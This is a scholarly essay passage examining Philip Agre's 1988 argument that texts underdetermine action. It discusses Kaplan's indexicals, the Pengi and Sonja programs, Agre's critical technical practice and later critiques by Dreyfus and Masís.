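Short written directions often work, even though Agre suggests that texts settle little. Agre and Chapman gave three people who did not know the area a single sentence of directions from Agre's flat in Boston to the subway, about three blocks away. The sentence mentioned Essex Street, although there was no sign for it near the junction, and left out a parking lot and a detour around a fence. All three took the right route.

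Much of the instructions' meaning came from the surroundings. "The hill", for example, was clear because only one hill was visible from the junction. Meaningness offers a general version of this explanation, in which the writer and reader must share nearly all the relevant background, and an instruction supplies only the small part the reader may lack. A recipe that calls for two eggs doesn't have to mention removing the shells.

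But the words must contribute something, or "left" and "right" would have served the three walkers equally well. Philosophers of language have a standard account of what stays the same from one use to the next. Kaplan (1989), in *Demonstratives*, distinguishes two kinds of meaning. The "character" of an expression is a rule fixed by linguistic convention, such as the rule that "I" refers to the speaker or writer. The "content" is what somebody says by using the expression on a particular occasion, and it is determined by the character together with the context. If two people say "I was insulted yesterday" on different days, the character is the same but the content is different.

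This is a serious objection to the claim that texts have no meaning apart from use. The character of "I" does not depend on who is speaking, and competent speakers know that character before they meet any particular case. Kaplan also gives the example "All persons alive in 1977 will have died by 2077," whose content stays the same no matter who says it or when. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that all texts are indeterminate.

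A reader who knows the rule for a word still has to work out what the word refers to. Kaplan himself notes that he might use "here" on two occasions without recognising that he was in the same place. Philosophers disagree about what fixes the reference of a word like "that". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indexicals* surveys theories that appeal to the speaker's intention, a pointing gesture or whatever is most prominent at the time.

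Philosophers also disagree about how many expressions work this way. Some hold that when a teacher says "Every student has a pencil", the sentence is about the students in that class. Others hold that it is literally about every student in the universe, and that the teacher uses it to assert something narrower. On both views, a listener has to work out which students the teacher means.

Agre draws his own answer to the question of convention from a mistake he made at seventeen, when he was looking for Connecticut Avenue in the suburbs of Washington. He saw the name on a sign in the median, about 50 feet before a major intersection, and decided he was already on the avenue. He drove several miles before he realised that such a sign names the cross street ahead. Agre concludes that social conventions fix the methods people use to find out what a symbol refers to in a given setting, rather than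 forming a table that matches symbols with things.

These methods are similar to Kaplan's characters, since both lead from a setting to a referent and stay the same across occasions. Agre adds the driver's activity, including the search for a particular road that makes the sign relevant. But a shared method makes some interpretations wrong, including his. The story supports the thesis that words and conventions constrain the answer and the reader has to find it, which is more moderate than "fundamentally indeterminate".

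In Agre and Chapman's videotapes of people playing video games together, a player told "Turn left!" usually did not turn at once. There might be no doorway yet, or a monster on the right that the player had to kill first. Viewers generally agreed that the player had carried out the instruction anyway. The rule for "left" is clear, but it does not settle when to turn or what to do beforehand. If the only sensible turn was to the right, a player might assume that the speaker had said the wrong word and turn right without comment. Players could recognise such a slip only because "left" had kept its usual meaning.

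### Things nobody can see yet

Instructions can also be about things that are out of sight. At an art gallery, an attendant shouted to a waiting crowd that they could sit on the chairs, look through the windows at the back wall or go up on the balcony, but must not lean against the side wall. Nobody in the crowd had seen the room, which the artists had filled with strange wooden structures. People repeated parts of the sentence to one another, and Agre found it as hard to remember as nonsense syllables. The attendant knew the room and did not seem to notice the difficulty.

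Agre suggests that listeners normally place absent things in a setting they know or can imagine, as when someone hearing a story about cooking pictures it in their own kitchen. The gallery crowd had no suitable setting to use. He admits that he does not understand how listeners do this.

But the crowd did understand part of the sentence. They knew that there was a balcony and that one wall was off limits. Once inside, Agre could look for the balcony because he had heard about it. One would expect this if the words had a stable meaning that listeners could grasp before they found the things the words referred to.

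### How far the evidence goes

Agre does not offer the stories as proof, and most of them could not prove his claims. He had usually formed a view about representation before he explained his own mistakes, and he inferred some of the crucial silent phrases afterwards. He also collected mostly failures, which reveal hidden assumptions but don't show how often people read a text without difficulty. The videotapes are better evidence because other observers can replay them and disagree. However, they only cover words used on paper or aloud, so the claims about silent speech still rest on introspection.

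As of 2026, language models can carry out many written instructions in settings that their designers did not prepare, and some of them control robots. Agre wrote long before these systems, and the comparison with his thesis is not his. Their success shows that a machine can learn to relate words to new surroundings without a hand-written table of referents. It does not show that the words alone determine what to do, since a trained model brings a great deal of background to each instruction, as a cook does to a recipe. Success rates alone cannot show whether the words would be enough without that background. Experimenters could learn more by giving a robot the same sentence in rooms where it calls for different actions, and recording whether the robot asks for help when two objects fit the description. They could also let it practise with a three-drawer cabinet, start using a fourth drawer,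 and then ask it for something from the bottom drawer.

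## The words of AI research and critical technical practice

### Words in single quotation marks

Much of Agre's evidence consists of short phrases such as "the bottom drawer". He uses double quotation marks to quote words and single ones to call a technical word into question. Heard as ordinary English, 'content' suggests a container with something in it, 'structure' suggests a building, and 'world' begins to sound odd in 'world model'. Agre knows that scare quotes are unpopular, and he adds that quoting a word does not prove it useless and that he doesn't mean to insult the people who use it.

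Agre thinks this kind of attention reopens the question of which metaphors suit a technical vocabulary. The question matters if metaphors influence what researchers build. For example, a researcher who thinks of a sentence as a jar that holds its meaning will expect to take the meaning out and pass it on unchanged, and will design a program with a place to store it. If the researcher thinks instead of a cook using a recipe, they will want a program that can examine its surroundings, as the cook looks around the kitchen.

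Agre's most detailed example is the vocabulary of data structures. Programmers say they 'inspect', 'modify' and 'transport' a structure. These words describe what people do to physical materials such as paper, and Agre points out that they apply to abstractions inside a computer only by extension. He also thinks the metaphor of pointing matters more than the stored number that implements a pointer.

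A shared vocabulary does not prove that the words influenced the design, since programmers may have chosen them afterward. Influence is more plausible where engineers had a real choice, as with a robot that can either look at solid objects or keep a full description of them. Agre would need dated records of what people said and built to show which came first, and he offers none.

When Agre explains his mistake with the newspaper, he puts "the front of the section" in double quotation marks, although he never noticed himself saying it. He admits that he isn't sure what he means by quoting the phrase, except that he wants to mean "something fairly literal".

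### Stories from a notebook

In one of the essay's notes, Agre describes adding lettered dividers to a long file. He repeated the current letter to himself but kept forgetting whether "c" was the last section or the next one. After a few more letters he noticed this and stopped to type the note.

This resembles a method that Agre (1997) describes in *Toward a Critical Technical Practice*, the chapter about his years in AI. He had set out to collect examples of real-life planning. When something interesting happened while he was washing dishes or carrying out the trash, he wrote it down in as much detail as he could remember and invented names for the parts that seemed relevant to some technical concern. He and Chapman called the method intermediation, because the names worked best at an intermediate level of abstraction. One name was "hassle", for a small recurring trouble in a routine, such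 as cutlery sliding into the waste disposal. Once Agre had written up one hassle, he began to notice similar ones in other activities. He used the method regularly for a couple of years.

AI researchers already used introspection as a source of ideas but not as evidence, because they judged an idea by whether the resulting program worked. Agre says his method differs from theirs because he recorded episodes of everyday activity, whereas introspection is an attempt to observe mental processes under special conditions. The distinction fits the photocopier story better than the file-drawer story, which depends on a guess about silent speech.

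Agre concedes that anyone who looks for hassles will find them, but he replies that writing out a whole episode raised further questions, often unrelated to what he had been looking for. That is a good reason to think the notebook could surprise him. It doesn't show that another observer would have written down the same details, or that his categories were the right ones. This may not matter much for stories meant only as prompts, since readers can check the descriptions against their own routines.

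### Pengi and the programs around the essay

When Agre wrote in 1988 that he did not yet know how to turn philosophy back into technical practice, he had already worked on two programs. The first, RA, moves blocks in a simulated world and reasons afresh about its situation from moment to moment instead of making a plan and carrying it out. Chapman wrote the second, Pengi, with some help from Agre in the later stages. Its player controls a penguin in a maze of ice blocks and can kill the bees that chase it by kicking blocks into them. In *Pengi*, Agre and Chapman (1987) describe the program's behaviour as "complex, apparently planful activity" that does not require explicit models of the world.

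A conventional program would name every object on the screen and record facts about it, such as `(at block-213 427 991)` and `(next-to block-213 bee-23)`. *Situated Activity*, a set of notes on the approach, contrasts these with entries such as `the-block-I'm-pushing`. That entry is "indexical" because it identifies a block by its relation to the player, and "functional" because it identifies the block by its role in what the player is doing. A different block can fill that role a second later without any change to the program's rules.

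This saves a lot of matching. With 30 blocks and 5 bees, a rule about any block next to any bee has 150 pairs to consider, while a rule about the bee on the other side of this block has only one case.

The same notes show how simple rules can produce organised behaviour. One rule makes the penguin run away when something is chasing it, and the other makes it kick through a wall it runs into. Together they make the penguin run, kick and run again for as long as the chase lasts. This repetition comes from the rules' interaction with the game, not from a loop written by the programmer.

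Agre separates this kind of representation from the essay's subject. Pengi's success is therefore not evidence for his claims about directions and recipes, since nobody gives Pengi a text to interpret. Pengi does not read an entry such as `the-bee-I-am-attacking` as an English phrase and work out which bee it means. Masís quotes Agre's later explanation that such an expression designates a role that an object might play in an activity.

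Chapman's instruction-using program is more relevant. His own MIT thesis (Chapman 1990) presents a later version, called Sonja, and claims contributions to both the theory of activity and computational linguistics. Sonja plays a video game and can use advice that a person gives it during play, so it has to relate words to a changing situation. However, a game has far fewer kinds of object than a kitchen, and its designer knows all of them in advance.

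By 1997, Agre had become critical of both his own programs, RA and Pengi. Each views its world from above, as if it were a diagram. RA's blocks have their names written on them, and the program's symbols connect to those names automatically. He had criticised this kind of ready-made link between name and thing in logic-based schemes. Pengi has a more realistic model of vision, but no body and so no real location. Anything on the screen might matter at any moment, and the program can keep track of an object only by following it across the screen.

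Agre still thought that both programs had introduced useful methods, but he concluded that Pengi was not the clear alternative he and Chapman had hoped for. This conclusion also limits the claim about metaphors, since changing how they talked about activity was not enough to produce a new kind of program. Older assumptions entered the program through the choice of a game and the overhead view of the screen.

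### Why criticism was hard to hear

Agre attributes part of the difficulty to his education. He started graduate school knowing little besides mathematics and computing, and for several years every research topic he tried led him back to a solution somebody had already found. In concept learning, for example, he kept arriving at the idea that all possible concepts form a lattice, an ordering from the specific to the general. If "red square" and "red circle" are both examples of an unknown concept, the narrowest concept in the lattice that covers both is "red shape". He could not see how else to explain learning.

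At first Agre could not get help from other fields either, because he read everything as a description of a mechanism. He found the philosopher Martin Heidegger's *Being and Time* and Garfinkel's *Studies in Ethnomethodology* impenetrable. He made progress when he stopped translating them into technical terms and read them as accounts of what ordinary activity is like. The historian of ideas Michel Foucault then gave him a way to treat two rival schools, such as behaviourism and the cognitive psychology that replaced it, as parts of one intellectual formation with a history. Agre thinks he could follow Foucault's *Archaeology of Knowledge* because its structuralism was close to his technical habits of thought. Much of the money for this reading came from the Hertz Foundation, whose purpose was to support military research, and later from the Pentagon's research agency.

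When Agre took these ideas back to AI researchers, they asked him for a program that solved problems better than theirs. He came to think this reasonable-sounding demand was almost impossible to meet because of how the field used its words. Inside a program, a "plan" is a specific data structure that works much like a computer program. But when researchers talked about people, they could call any orderly behaviour the result of a plan. A critic who denied that people run stored programs therefore seemed to be denying that human behaviour has any order. If the critic built something different, researchers could still describe it as having plans or knowledge and conclude that it was nothing new.

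Something like this happened to Pengi. Vera and Simon classified it as a symbolic system, which their definition of a symbol allowed. Matthew Ginsberg criticised a scheme called universal plans and extended his criticism to several other systems, including Pengi. Chapman replied in *Penguins Can Make Cake* that activity does not require plans at all.

Such redescriptions can be fair, and a common vocabulary helps people compare systems that look different. But redescription becomes a problem when a theory's defenders wouldn't accept any possible program as a counterexample. Agre allows that colleagues who saw nothing radically new in an innovation would be right in some respects and wrong in others. He and Terry Winograd, another critic of AI, had each argued in print that the other's technical ideas were less novel than the language used to describe them, and Agre thought both were right.

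### Critical technical practice

Agre uses this history to propose a way of working for people who build systems. A researcher who thinks a project rests on a mistaken view of human nature first works out what trouble the mistake would cause in practice, then looks for that trouble in the technical work. If it is there, the researcher treats it as a symptom of a deeper confusion, reformulates the ideas and starts again, expecting a different and more instructive difficulty. The same person has to be both designer and critic. Agre thinks critics should judge a project by how rigorously it deals with the difficulties in its own design, even if they reject its assumptions.

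Agre's method is weakest when the predicted trouble does not appear. He suggests asking why people have overlooked it, since vague language, notation or the design of an experiment may be hiding it, but he does not add that the critic may have been wrong. A critic who ignores that possibility could keep looking for hidden failures in a system that works well. The method needs agreement beforehand about what result would count against the criticism.

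The 1988 essay does not use the phrase "critical technical practice", but it contains some elements of the idea. Agre writes that philosophical analyses have regularly helped him interpret difficulties in his technical work. His discussion of pointers works this way. It starts with algorithms that become unmanageable as problems grow and arrives at a doubtful assumption about what symbols are. His single quotation marks serve the same purpose.

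The essay does not explain, as Agre's later work does, why this examination is so difficult. It traces some habits of thought to philosophy and linguistics but does not discuss the funding and institutions of AI or criticize Agre's own programs. It also reflects a confidence that he later lost. In 1988 he suspected that doubts about world models would "suddenly seem completely obvious once viable alternatives start coming on the market". In the 1997 chapter he calls the idea of alternatives misleading, because a researcher trained in a field cannot make a clean break with its methods. Reading the later programme into the essay would hide this change of mind.

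### Readers of the chapter

Mateas and Sengers, who edited the book in which the essay reappeared in 2003, had already welcomed research on the stories that people in AI tell about their work. In *Narrative Intelligence*, their introduction to the symposium, they argued that this research could expose systematic problems caused by those stories and suggest new approaches. In the review that praised Agre's theoretical discussion, Montfort used the phrase "critical technical practice" for Sengers's chapter, which draws on the anti-psychiatry movement to diagnose incoherent behaviour in computer agents.

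Later scholars rarely cited the chapter. In March 2026, the registry Crossref listed three works that cite it, though such lists are often incomplete. The earliest, by Jarmo Sarkkinen and Helena Karsten in 2005, is about verbal and visual representations in the design of information systems. The Pengi paper, by contrast, had many citations by 1997, which Agre attributed partly to a new military interest in autonomous battlefield robots.

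The second is by Simon Penny, an artist who taught art and robotics at Carnegie Mellon. In *Enactive* (Penny 2017), a draft of an article published in 2019, he argues that theories of the mind neglect the intelligence in bodily skills such as a potter's. He quotes Agre's remark that theories tend to "lean on distinctions that writing captures". In the 1988 text, Agre is discussing what writing leaves out of speech, such as tone and gaze. Penny reasonably extends the remark to manual skill, but this goes further than Agre, who explains even opening a file drawer by a phrase in the head.

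In the third work, Munn and Badri (2025, in *Culture machine*) examine a list of 500,000 terms that Meta used to balance the training data of MetaCLIP, a model that matches images with text. They argue that deciding which details of a culture are salient is a political act, and object that the list leaves out feelings, personal relationships and oral tradition. In support, they quote Agre's observation that "reasoning about X requires representations of X", and that these must encode all the salient details.

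In the corresponding passage of the 1988 text, Agre describes a view he is attacking. He puts 'reasoning' in single quotation marks, then complains about how much it takes to build such complete representations. Unless he changed his mind for the 2003 chapter, Munn and Badri attribute to him the standard he was criticising. He might well have agreed with their objection to MetaCLIP's list, which does not depend on the quotation.

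### Heidegger and the limits of programs

Masís's criticism is about Agre's larger project, of which the essay is a small part. Heidegger distinguished the "ready-to-hand", such as a hammer in use, from the "present-at-hand", such as the same hammer examined as an object with properties. Masís credits Agre with trying to program ready-to-hand relations to things, where earlier AI had programmed only present-at-hand ones. He reports that Dreyfus learned from the attempt that equipment is better understood as an invitation to act than as an object with a function attached.

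Dreyfus nevertheless considered Pengi a dead end. When a block with a certain function comes close to the penguin, a rule determines the response, and the program learns nothing. The game's designers also decided in advance what can be relevant, whereas people cope with things that become relevant unexpectedly.

Masís also makes a more general argument from Heidegger, for whom human existence is not a set of properties that a person already has, because people partly make their own existence by living it. Masís reasons that a program deals only with particular things and their behaviour, and cannot contain the openness in which things come to matter to somebody. He also cites Heidegger's protest that he never meant to reduce the essence of human beings to knowing how to handle knives and forks or take the tram. Masís published the paper in 2014 and posted it to the preprint server arXiv in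 December 2025. The abstract there restates his conclusion that Agre's lasting contribution was to make technical work reflective about its history and philosophy, not to produce a workable Heideggerian AI.

Agre's own texts allow a reply, since he did not claim for his programs everything that this argument denies them. Masís himself quotes Agre as writing that Pengi does not understand what it is doing, and that no computer ever has to any significant degree. In the 1997 chapter, Agre finds the intellectual value of technical exercises in their limits and failures, so a program that falls short of Heidegger's description can still be useful if it shows where it falls short. Dreyfus also acknowledged that Agre had never claimed to be on the way to building a human being.

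This reply does not answer all of Masís's case, because Agre did hope that Heidegger's account of everyday activity could guide the design of programs, and Pengi captured very little of it. Masís's general argument is harder to assess. Masís writes that if a program could capture what Heidegger calls the ontological, what it captured would not be ontological. That makes the conclusion true by definition, so no program could count as evidence for or against it. Dreyfus's complaints about fixed rules and missing learning are easier to test, and they apply more strongly to Pengi than to programs that learn their responses through training.
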